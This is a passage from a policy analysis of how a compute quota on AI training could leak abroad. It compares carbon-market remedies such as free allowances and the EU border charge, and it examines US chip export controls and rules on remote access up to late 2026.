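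Training can be interrupted and resumed, because developers save the state of a run at regular intervals and restart from the last saved copy when something breaks. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. The saved copy is a file, so a developer that lost access to one data centre could in principle continue in another with similar equipment. The main risk is having no other large cluster to use, and Moonshot may now be in that position.

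A developer that cannot rent computing power has to build its own data centre. Finke cites a record construction time of about four months, which matches xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the company says it installed 100,000 H100s in 122 days in 2024. xAI had an empty factory to put them in, used gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection, and could buy the chips. A developer without those advantages would take longer. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site, which is closer to what the last row of the table requires.

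Finke uses these figures to recommend that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. Members would need that time to respond if a lagging non-member began building a site for a run at the permitted limit. The recommendation assumes that construction times stay the same, but he notes that they could fall if data centres of the smallest size the agreement restricts became easier to build.

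Renting would be much quicker than building if suitable chips were available, and they may be at the moment. After the US government restricted Chinese customers, Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace them, The Business Times reported. The price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though one month's price movement could have other causes. If the United States now imposed a quota that covered only training on its own soil, American developers would find foreign data centres looking for customers.

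A strict quota would make moving easier in one respect. The size of a frontier run hinders only developers that want to train at the frontier, and a run far below today's frontier could still exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The 300 servers that the Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia would contain about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server. If those were H100s, they could reach seven times MIRI's limit in three months, using about as much electricity as a large hospital. Construction times would hardly slow a run of that size, and an inspector looking for giant data centres would miss it.

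## Free allowances and border charges

Carbon markets have two main remedies for leakage. Regulators can give firms some of their allowances free, which makes it cheaper to stay, or charge importers the domestic carbon price, which makes it less profitable to supply the market from abroad. The European Union has used free allowances since 2005 and is gradually replacing them with a border charge. Both remedies change what a firm pays, so they fit a compute quota with tradeable allowances much better than one that forbids large training runs.

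### How free allocation works

A regulator that gives allowances away has to decide how many each firm gets. Bornstein and Bedi describe the two usual methods. Under grandfathering, the allocation is a share of the firm's own past emissions:

free allowances = scaling factor × historical emissions

In the running example, a regulator that used this method with 10 units of past training per developer and a factor of 0.6 would give each developer 6 units. The method favours whoever trained most in the base period, and it gives developers who expect a quota another reason to train heavily before it starts.

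Under benchmarking, the more common method, the allocation follows production:

free allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the emissions per unit of output that the regulator regards as efficient. Some schemes base it on the most efficient 10% of producers of each product. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator can raise it for firms that seem likely to leave.

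Free allowances and border charges affect the decision to leave very differently. In an invented example, a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, and an allowance costs €80. Excluding carbon costs, making the steel abroad and shipping it back would cost €100 more per tonne of steel.

| Free allocation | Carbon cost per tonne of steel at home | Extra cost of production abroad | Cheaper location |
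|---|---|---|---|
| None | €160 | €100 | Abroad |
| A fixed gift that the firm keeps if it leaves | €160 | €100 | Abroad |
| 1.4 allowances for each tonne produced at home | €48 | €100 | Home |

A fixed allocation of free allowances makes the owners richer but does not reduce their incentive to move production abroad. If they close the plant, they can sell the allowances and still save €160 on every tonne they make elsewhere. An allocation tied to output does reduce that incentive, because each tonne made at home earns €112 of allowances that a tonne made abroad does not. The owners also still have a reason to cut the plant's emissions, since each tonne of CO2 avoided saves €80.

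Real schemes often fall between these cases. From 2013 to 2020, for instance, a European plant kept its full allocation as long as it produced at least half as much as in its base period. A struggling cement maker could therefore profit by running its kilns just enough to stay above that threshold.

Tying allowances to output also has drawbacks. It acts as a subsidy for production, so the price of steel reflects only part of the cost of its carbon emissions, and builders have less reason to use less steel or choose another material. The allocation can also be generous. *EU ETS free allowances* (Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher, 2026) describes a surplus of free allowances in Europe and discusses whether producers should sell, hold or surrender theirs.

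### Free allowances for AI companies

Bornstein and Bedi also propose free allowances for AI, to prevent what they call "AI leakage", in which companies relocate to avoid buying allowances for computation. They suppose, by analogy with carbon, that companies would relocate, but present no evidence from AI companies.

Their allowances cover only inference, the running of finished models for users. They fear that capping all the computation used in AI development would be harsh and unrealistic, and would damage research. Companies could therefore train as much as they liked. The free allowances are meant to prevent leakage, which here means companies moving inference abroad.

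Their mathematical model shows what a free allowance does and doesn't change. A company uses x operations a year. Using more improves its results but costs money, and the company can buy or sell allowances at a fixed price. It maximises:

−1/x^k − a·x + b·y

Here k describes how quickly results improve with computation, a is the running cost per operation, b is the allowance price, and y is the number of allowances the company sells (negative if it buys). The company's best amount of computation is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without the scheme and x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) with it.

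The number of free allowances does not appear in either formula. With k = 1 and both prices at 0.01, a company uses 10 units of computation without the scheme and 7.1 with it. Under the scheme, it sells 2.9 allowances if it receives 10 for free and buys 7.1 if it receives none. Free allowances therefore change the company's wealth but not how much computation it uses, like the fixed gift to the steelworks.

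That result assumes a fixed allocation, but under the benchmarking rule Bornstein and Bedi recommend, the allocation grows with use. They count operations as output and set the benchmark in watts per operation. With an assistance factor of 1, a company that just meets the benchmark would receive enough extra allowances to cover every extra operation. The allowance price would no longer affect its decision, so it would go back to 10 units. The scheme would still reward companies for using less electricity per operation, but it would no longer reduce the number of operations.

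So the form of free allocation that might keep companies from leaving also removes the limit. Carbon regulators can avoid this by scaling down everyone's allocation until the total fits under the cap. In the running example, such a rule would only determine how the four developers share 24 units.

Free allowances that developers forfeit when they leave can discourage them from moving their training abroad, but only if the gain from moving is close to the cost. If allowances trade at $200 million a unit, six free units are worth $1.2 billion a year to a developer. In the earlier relocation example, a developer stood to gain $6 billion by training abroad, and the move and the delay would cost it $3 billion. Forfeiting the free allowances cuts its gain to $4.8 billion, so it still leaves. A developer with a gain of $4 billion would stay, because forfeiting them would cut its gain to $2.8 billion,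 which is less than the $3 billion cost.

Free allowances cannot give all four developers the larger run, because each wants 10 units and the regulator has only 24 to distribute. It could give one developer 10, but the other three would have to share 14. If developers cannot trade allowances, the free ones also have no monetary value, because a developer can use them only for training that the quota already permits.

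The regulator would also have trouble choosing an output on which to base free allowances. If it based them on training, developers would earn more allowances by training more. If it based them on service to domestic customers, a developer could train a model abroad, bring it back and still receive the allowances.

### How the European border charge works

The EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on imports, to replace free allocation as protection against competitors with lower carbon costs (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). Importers began reporting emissions in 2023, and goods entering the EU have incurred the charge, which is calculated in six steps, since January 1, 2026.

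1. The importer checks whether the goods fall under the charge. S&P Global lists the sectors: iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU chose them, according to Moore, because they emit a lot of carbon and are vulnerable to leakage.

2. The importer establishes the embedded emissions, which are the emissions released in making the goods. These include emissions from certain inputs, called precursors. For cement and fertilisers they also include emissions from generating the electricity the factory used. Importers have to name the individual plant and its technology, and estimates may supply at most 20% of the total.

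3. An importer without data from the plant uses a default value that the Commission publishes. This spares the plant the expense of verification. Neder, who writes for the climate campaign group Sandbag, reports that default values may be the cheaper option for flat steel when a firm exports less than about 550 tonnes a year.

4. The importer subtracts an amount equal to the free allocation that European producers still receive. Otherwise imports would pay for emissions that domestic producers may release for free.

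5. The importer also subtracts any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad.

6. For each tonne of CO2 that remains, the importer surrenders one certificate, as Mondaq explains.

The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* sets the certificate price at the average auction price of European allowances, so importers and domestic producers face the same cost per tonne. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. It rose to €82.32 for the third, according to Crane's Turkish news report *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026). Importers cannot stockpile certificates for long because each July the Commission cancels unused ones bought two calendar years earlier, according to the Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates*.

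Suppose an importer brought 1,000 tonnes of steel into the EU in the third quarter of 2026. The plant emitted 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, both round numbers for illustration. European plants still get 97.5% of their benchmark allocation free this year, so the importer subtracts 1.365 tonnes from the 2 and owes certificates for the other 0.635. The whole shipment requires 635 certificates, which cost €52,273, or about €52 per tonne of steel.

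Under the schedule in the EU's 2023 law, free allocation shrinks every year and ends in 2034. The table repeats the calculation with the benchmark and the certificate price unchanged.

| Year | Share of benchmark still free | CO2 charged per tonne of steel | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.635 t | €52 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.279 t | €105 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2 t | €165 |

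A carbon price paid in the producer's country would reduce the importer's bill. If the producer had paid €10,000 for the emissions in this shipment, and the average certificate price for the year was €80, the importer would owe 125 fewer certificates.

New rules from November 2026 define what counts as a payment. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that they recognise the carbon-pricing systems of China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. The producer must first subtract any free allowances, refunds and other compensation, and an independent certifier must confirm that it paid the rest. Otherwise, governments could charge a carbon price and hand the money back, and their exporters could still claim the deduction. Neder expects very small deductions for Chinese firms, because China gives away so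 many of its allowances.

### Recent changes and early results

A 2025 law exempted anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. This freed about 90% of importers from the charge but kept about 99% of the emissions covered. The same law postponed the sale of certificates. According to Silva's *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026), importers can start buying certificates for their 2026 imports on February 1, 2027.

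On December 1, 2026, the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) from 2028 to 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium. A charge on steel alone encourages manufacturers to buy finished parts from abroad, since the steel inside them isn't charged. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) reports that the Commission had proposed about 180 products and Parliament 457. A product qualifies if carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. The extension would raise the annual value of covered imports from about €111 billion to €265 billion. The deal also includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream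 extension*).

Free allocation has proved hard to give up. According to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), the Commission's July 2026 review of the carbon market and a September draft by Peter Liese, Parliament's lead negotiator, would both increase it. Liese argued that industry needs the money to pay for cleaner production, but Sandbag opposes the increase.

Nobody has yet bought a certificate, so the charge's effect on leakage has not been measured. Early reports are about costs and paperwork. SMM's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* describes a shortage of verifiers for Asian stainless steel suppliers. Das, in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, reports higher costs and weaker European demand for small Indian exporters.

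Views differ on who will pay. The head of the steel company Trasteel said in EUROMETAL's *EU steel prices to rise as CBAM cost could reach €5B/y* (2026) that the charge on steel could reach €5 billion a year and that consumers would bear all of it. Sandbag's estimates for China suggest a more even split. With the charge fully phased in, fees on Chinese goods would total €1,385 million a year, but exporters would recover about €450 million of that through higher European prices.

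The available estimates of leakage come from economic models built before the charge existed. In Branger and Quirion's review, mean leakage was 14% without border charges and 6% with them. With other features of the models held constant, the charges lowered the rate by 6 percentage points. The model comparison by Böhringer and colleagues found a smaller drop in the mean, from 12% to 8%. Border charges do little to reduce leakage caused by cheaper fuel, which may explain why much of the leakage remains.

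These figures probably overstate how well the European charge (CBAM) works. Branger and Quirion found that border charges work best when they cover every sector and refund the carbon price to exporters. CBAM covers only a few sectors and gives exporters no refund.

### A border charge on training

A border charge for AI would follow the same steps as a carbon border charge, with embedded compute in place of embedded emissions. Embedded compute is the training compute attributed to a model or to a paid service that runs on it.

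Suppose a foreign developer trains a model with 10 units of compute and allowances in member states cost $200 million a unit. The developer owes a border charge of $2 billion. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the chips for one unit cost about $210 million, so allowances at this price would roughly double the cost of training. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word. If the developer sells 10^15 tokens in member markets, the charge is $2 per million tokens, and if it sells ten times as many, the charge is 20 cents per million. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output at its launch in 2025, so a $2 charge would be noticeable and a 20-cent charge fairly trivial.

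A border charge on steel can be set per tonne because each extra tonne causes more emissions. An AI model's training happens once, however many tokens the developer sells afterwards, so the regulator has to choose how to spread the charge across those tokens.

| How the charge works | Tokens sold in member markets | Tokens sold elsewhere | Total charge | Per million tokens in member markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
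| Whole run | 10^15 | Any number | $2 billion | $2.00 |
| Whole run | 10^16 | Any number | $2 billion | $0.20 |
| Members' share of sales | 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | $400 million | $0.40 |

Charging for the whole training run favours the largest sellers, and a new company that expects few customers in member states might not enter their markets. Charging only for the members' share avoids this and is closer to European practice, since the EU does not charge for steel that China sells to Vietnam. But a developer with most of its customers elsewhere would avoid most of the charge, even though its model is just as capable. The regulator would also need to know the developer's worldwide sales.

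Free allowances would reduce the charge further. If members' developers each receive 6 units free, equal treatment means that the foreign developer pays for only 4 of its 10 units, and its bill falls from $2 billion to $800 million. A regime that gave its own developers free allowances and still charged foreign developers in full would be openly favouring its own, which would also make the charge harder to defend under trade rules.

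The European rule on foreign carbon prices would also be useful here. A non-member that sold its own compute permits could claim a deduction from the border charge for what its developers paid. But it could also refund those developers through cheap electricity or free chips, so a regulator would have to subtract such subsidies from the deduction, and subsidies funded through military budgets would be hard to detect.

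### Finding out how much compute a model used

The border charge depends on how much compute was used to train a model, which developers often keep secret. For steel, an inspector can visit the plant, compare its records with its fuel purchases, and check them against the minimum amount of coal that a blast furnace needs to make a tonne of iron. A model's quality is weak evidence of its training compute, because a good team can sometimes match a rival's model with a tenth of the compute.

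The three summer 2025 models compared earlier show how large the error could be. They score within five points of one another on Epoch AI's index. The table applies the invented allowance price to Epoch AI's compute estimates for them, as if all three came from outside the regime.

| Model | Embedded compute (units) | Charge for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $1 billion |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | $132 million |
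| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.048 | $10 million |

A default value based on capability would therefore be very crude. If the regulator assumed that any model this capable had used as much compute as Grok 4, it would charge the Qwen model's developer a hundred times too much. That might be acceptable if it persuaded developers to open their records. A developer with an efficient model could save $990 million by proving it, while one that had used 5 units would accept the default.

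Published weights provide part of the answer. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

For Qwen3-235B, Alibaba reported 22 billion parameters in use per token and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives the 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the table. Anyone who downloads the model can check the parameter count, but they have to trust Alibaba on the token count, because the file would look the same if the company had reported half as many tokens. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, computation used to generate training data, and failed runs. A regulator would have to decide whether those count before anyone could verify them.

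Better evidence would have to come from the data centre's electricity records, chip logs and purchase documents. A developer would need to let inspectors in or ask the data centre's owner to cooperate. Either way, the verifier would need access to some of the most closely guarded computers in the world. Europe has faced a mild version of this problem in China, where site visits require accredited verifiers. Neder reports that firms already accredited for the EU's own carbon market will get fast-track approval and can entrust the work to Chinese organisations.

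With so few frontier developers, an auditor could spend months on each model. But developers would have a strong incentive to underreport, since declaring 2 units instead of 10 would save a developer $1.6 billion.

### Models made from other models

Embedded compute becomes harder to define when one model is derived from another. Suppose a foreign developer trains a 10-unit model and never sells it, but uses another half a unit to distil it into a smaller model, which it sells in member states. The developer owes $100 million if only the smaller model's own training counts, and $2.1 billion if the larger model's training counts too.

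Under the precursor rule in the EU's carbon border charge, emissions from making an input count towards the finished product. Scrap metal is a gap in this rule, because an exporter that melts down scrap can report much lower emissions, even if the scrap is offcuts from metal that another factory has just produced. The European Commission has proposed counting the emissions in such pre-consumer scrap. A rule for AI would similarly have to trace a model back to the base model it started from and to any model whose outputs it was trained on.

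Training compute is hard to assign to individual products. If ten products descend from one 10-unit model and the regulator charges each for the full amount, it charges for 100 units when only 10 were used. If the products share the 10 units, the charge on the first depends on how many will follow. A foreign model might also have been trained using a member's model, whose developer has already surrendered allowances for it. Counting that earlier training would charge for it twice, while ignoring it would reward the copying that helps non-members keep up.

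Open-weight models don't pass through customs. A company in a member state can download a foreign model for free, train it a little further and sell the result locally. The foreign developer has sold nothing there, so the regulator would have to charge the domestic company. If fifty companies host the same model, the regulator must divide the charge among them or collect it per token.

A company could also import work done with a model instead of the model itself. An engineering firm in a non-member state can use a powerful model to design a bridge and sell the drawings to a company in a member state. The EU's new list of steel and aluminium products addresses the same problem for metals, but its thresholds require officials to estimate what share of a product's cost comes from carbon. Officials could not reliably estimate what share of the cost of a bridge design or a piece of software comes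 from training compute.

### Resource shuffling

Even perfect records would not stop a producer from choosing which of its products to send where, as California found with electricity. Its carbon market, which began in 2013, requires importers to surrender allowances for power from other states. If an importer can name the power plant, the plant's own emissions count; otherwise the importer uses a default of 0.428 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, less than half of what a typical coal plant emits.

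Suppose a supplier sells 100 megawatt-hours of coal power to California and 100 of hydropower to Oregon. If it swaps the customers, California's recorded emissions fall by about 100 tonnes and its importers need no allowances. This is called resource shuffling, and it leaves total emissions unchanged because the same plants produce the same power. An importer with a coal contract could also let it expire and buy power of unknown origin, which is counted at the default emissions rate, while the coal plant finds another buyer.

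Something like this happened at the Four Corners coal plant in New Mexico. Southern California Edison sold its share to an Arizona utility in 2013, and the units it had partly owned kept running. A separate California law against long-term investment in coal power also pushed the company to sell, so the carbon market was at most part of the cause. California's regulator prohibits resource shuffling, but its list of permitted transactions still allows a good deal of it.

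Chinese steelmakers could do much the same under CBAM. Sandbag calculates that the EU buys only 0.8% of China's flat steel, about 2.5 million tonnes. One new low-carbon plant with a capacity of a million tonnes could supply nearly all of this if the maker blended its output with scrap, and the other 99% of China's flat steel production could continue unchanged. If China sent Europe only its cleanest goods, annual fees for all covered products would fall from €1,385 million to €303 million. Chinese exporters would make a net gain of €147 million, because European prices would have risen.

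Suppose a foreign developer has 12 units of compute. If it trained one large model for all its customers, it would owe $2.4 billion in border charges. It would owe $400 million if it split the same compute between a 2-unit model for member states and a 10-unit model for everyone else.

This puts an AI company at a greater disadvantage than a steelmaker. Clean steel is as strong as dirty steel, but a 2-unit model will usually be worse than a 10-unit one, and in member states it would have to compete with domestic models of 6 units. The charge would then achieve its commercial purpose of keeping members' developers from losing customers at home to a rival with a larger training run. It would not improve safety, because the 10-unit model would still exist. The developer could also use the large model to train the small one, which would recover part of the lost quality unless the rules on derived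 models prevented it.

A regulator could respond by charging for all the training a company does, regardless of what it sells. This would be broader than the charge European steel importers face. Companies could also easily evade it by selling in member markets through a separate affiliate, unless regulators could count the whole group's training.

### Sales outside the member states

A border charge protects members' developers only in their home markets. European steelmakers have complained for years that they lose their free allowances under CBAM and must then compete in Asia and America with producers that pay no carbon price. A refund on exports would fix this for steel, but it would also remove the carbon price from everything Europe sells abroad.

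For AI, an export refund would weaken the quota's effect on all of a developer's training, because the developer serves domestic and foreign customers with the same model. If 60% of its sales are exports and it gets back 60% of what it paid for allowances, the effective price of every unit of training falls from $200 million to $80 million.

A refund also couldn't make up for a worse model, since a foreign customer may prefer a 10-unit model to a cheaper 6-unit one.

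### When the quota has no price

The effect of a border charge depends most on whether allowances are tradeable. If they are, a developer that wants a 10-unit run can stay at home and buy the allowances. Training abroad might save it $2 billion, but a matching border charge would cancel that saving on whatever it sells in member states. The developer would then have little reason to move, which is roughly how CBAM is supposed to work for steel.

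If the quota forbids the run, there is no allowance price for the border charge to match, so the regulator has to invent one. In the relocation example, a $2 billion charge would still leave the developer $1 billion better off abroad. The charge would have to exceed $300 million a unit to keep the developer at home. A developer that expects to gain $30 billion would pay almost anything a regulator could plausibly ask. Paying would also let it sell a model that its domestic rivals may not build at any price, and members' governments would find that hard to explain to those rivals.

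Payment does not bring the run under the cap, either. European importers can buy as many certificates as they need, because certificates are separate from the limited stock of allowances. Similarly, a foreign developer could pay for 10 units while the members' developers still used all 24 of theirs. California's approach is stricter, since electricity importers must surrender allowances from the state's own capped supply. If foreign AI developers had to do this, a 10-unit run would leave 14 units for the members' developers, and the cap would apply to all the training behind models sold in member states. The rule would also let a wealthy foreign rival outbid domestic developers and leave them short of allowances.

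Neither version would restrain a developer with no customers in member states, such as a military laboratory.

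## Export controls on chips, rented computing and models

A developer with no customers in member states can ignore a border charge, but it still needs chips. Members could therefore limit leakage by using export controls to deny it chips. An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or services abroad. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since 2022, which provides direct evidence of the effects of denying chips, although those controls were never meant to limit the total amount of training worldwide.

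### Why chips are the easiest input to withhold

Frontier training requires advanced chips, electricity, data, researchers and algorithms. Most countries can generate electricity, researchers can emigrate, and data and algorithms can cross borders as files. But advanced chips depend on so few suppliers that a few governments could cut off the supply.

AI chip production depends on a few companies, according to the notes to Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips, and probably only two or three factories run the process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that these factories need to print circuit patterns on silicon. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth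 memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

American law already reaches all four stages through the foreign direct product rule, which Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) explains. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American design software or equipment, the United States claims the right to block its sale, even when no American company takes part. A foreign company that sells it anyway risks being put on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American suppliers. Most companies comply because they can't do without those suppliers.

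The United States could withhold chips from non-members before Taiwan or the Netherlands had joined a quota regime. The regime would then depend on the law of a single government, which could change it at any time. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also warns that broad use of the foreign-product rule would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

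Under MIRI's Article VI, all members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved. The article is stricter about chipmaking equipment, for which even members could not presume approval. A chip factory keeps producing for much longer than the few years an AI chip is useful, and a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

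Inspectors would follow production from the lithography machines and memory through to the finished servers. AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips and the controls would have little effect on other electronics. If smuggling could not be stopped, the fallback would be a ban on making any new AI chips, which would also mean giving up their harmless uses.

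### Fewer chips mean longer runs

A shortage of chips makes a large training run slower, not impossible. For H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the earlier formula for training compute gives:

running time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Chips | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 7 hours |
| 50,000 | 580 days | 14 hours |
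| 10,000 | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 29 days |

A country with 10,000 chips would need eight years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which is twice the size of Grok 4's. Nobody would spend that long on one, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished and many of the chips would have failed. In practice, such a country cannot do frontier training, but it could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

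Chip denial is therefore much better suited to a quota set near the frontier than to one set far below it. Members enforcing a low quota would have to stop non-members from assembling a few hundred chips rather than tens of thousands, and smuggling on that smaller scale is much harder to prevent.

### American policy from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls aimed to cut China off from the best AI chips altogether, and they covered civilian as well as military buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that a control on military customers alone would have achieved little, because China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology.

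The first version of the controls relied heavily on a threshold for the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could design around, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The US government also underestimated how far developers could get with larger numbers of weaker chips. It tightened the rules in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added 140 companies and other organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List. The December update also exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes. That exemption is a small precedent for a group of countries that restrict outsiders but not one another.

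The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any other measure to rationing computing power by country. It set no ceiling for eighteen close allies and a presumption of denial for exports to arms-embargoed countries, including China. Every other country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, by CSIS's conversion. A government could double its ceiling by signing an agreement with the United States, and a company that met strict security standards could accumulate up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

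The rule also required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. These limits directly restrained investment leakage, though their purpose was to keep the industry American.

CSIS describes the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling alone could not have done this, because a country that put all 49,901 H100-equivalents into one cluster could complete a 10^26 run in 58 days. The ceiling would have become much more restrictive only as frontier training runs grew. The same cluster would take 290 days to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, and four years to complete one five times larger.

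A company could also import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's ceiling. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that one buyer could set up several shell companies and collect a large cluster this way. It recommended lowering the threshold to around 300.

The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Export policy both tightened and loosened between those dates.

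On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, stopped presuming denial for some chip sales to China. It now decides case by case on chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies for case-by-case review. It has the same peak speed as the H100, so the running times in the table above also apply to it.

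Sellers must meet conditions that include independent testing, a ban on military use, a limit on sales to China relative to American sales, and a 25% tariff on chips made abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) cites Maxwell Roberts, an American policy analyst, who objects that BIS can hardly verify where the chips end up or who uses them. A quota regime would have the same problem if it licensed sales to non-members on condition that they did no frontier training.

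Some members of Congress wanted tighter controls instead. Six days after the January rule, a House committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for two years. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers satisfy American demand before exporting high-end chips.

BIS also drafted a licence requirement for the whole world, which became public in March 2026. Fudan University describes three tiers, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

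- An order of fewer than 1,000 chips would get light treatment.
- A larger order would need prior approval, and the buyer might have to disclose its business model and customers and accept inspections.
- An order of more than 200,000 chips would also need security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI.

The administration withdrew the draft on March 13. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, had objected that its global scope suggested it was a tool for bargaining with allies. The draft would also have been a poor fit for a strict quota, because by CSIS's conversion 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, enough to reach MIRI's limit in eight days.

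### Advantage is a different aim from restraint

American officials justify these rules on grounds of national advantage. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said the November 2026 rule on rented chips would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the United States also wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

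Without a quota, a chip that China cannot buy goes to someone else, often an American company, and the rules don't limit what that company trains. Export controls then change who does the training more than they change the total amount. In the running example, suppose members withhold chips that could do 2 units of training a year, and their own developers buy them instead. Non-members' training falls from 8 units to 6 and members' training rises from 40 to 42, so the world total stays at 48.

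With a quota, members' developers cannot use the extra chips for more training, so denying chips to non-members starts to reduce total training. The table assumes that, without this denial, non-members would respond to the quota by raising their training from 8 units to 12.

| Units per year, with the quota | Members | Non-members | World | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export controls | 24 | 12 | 36 | 25% |
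| Controls prevent most of the increase | 24 | 9 | 33 | 6% |
| Controls cut training below its earlier level | 24 | 6 | 30 | −13% |

Members can attribute these reductions to the quota only if they adopt the controls along with it. Controls that would have existed anyway, such as US controls on exports to China, belong in the baseline.

### Rented computing

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy, because BIS did not consider supplying computing power over the cloud to be an export. It reached that conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives results, and no hardware or code crosses the border.

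Buying the chips through a foreign subsidiary was already restricted before Washington issued guidance on such purchases in mid-2026. Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance mostly clarified existing rules. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to address renting chips remotely. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would give BIS power over remote access itself. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, reports that the Senate has its own version. Neither bill had become law by early December.

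The rule of November 19, 2026 took a different route and attached the restriction to the chip. A seller now needs a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several features that would be useful in a quota regime:

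- The nationality of the customer's ultimate parent company counts, so a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't escape.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A customer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a training run among linked sites.
- The rule also covers later changes of use. An owner that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before transferring them to serve Chinese ones above the threshold.
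- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A Chinese customer with just under that much computing power would need 52 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only 38 days to reach MIRI's limit. The threshold makes sense for keeping Chinese companies away from the frontier, but a regime with MIRI's limit would need a far lower one.

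The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted this sort of extension in May 2025. Smuggling had appeared in South-east Asia after the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and Carnegie expected it to move next to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. A regime that named individual non-members would probably have to keep adding countries in the same way, unlike one that denied chips to all non-members.

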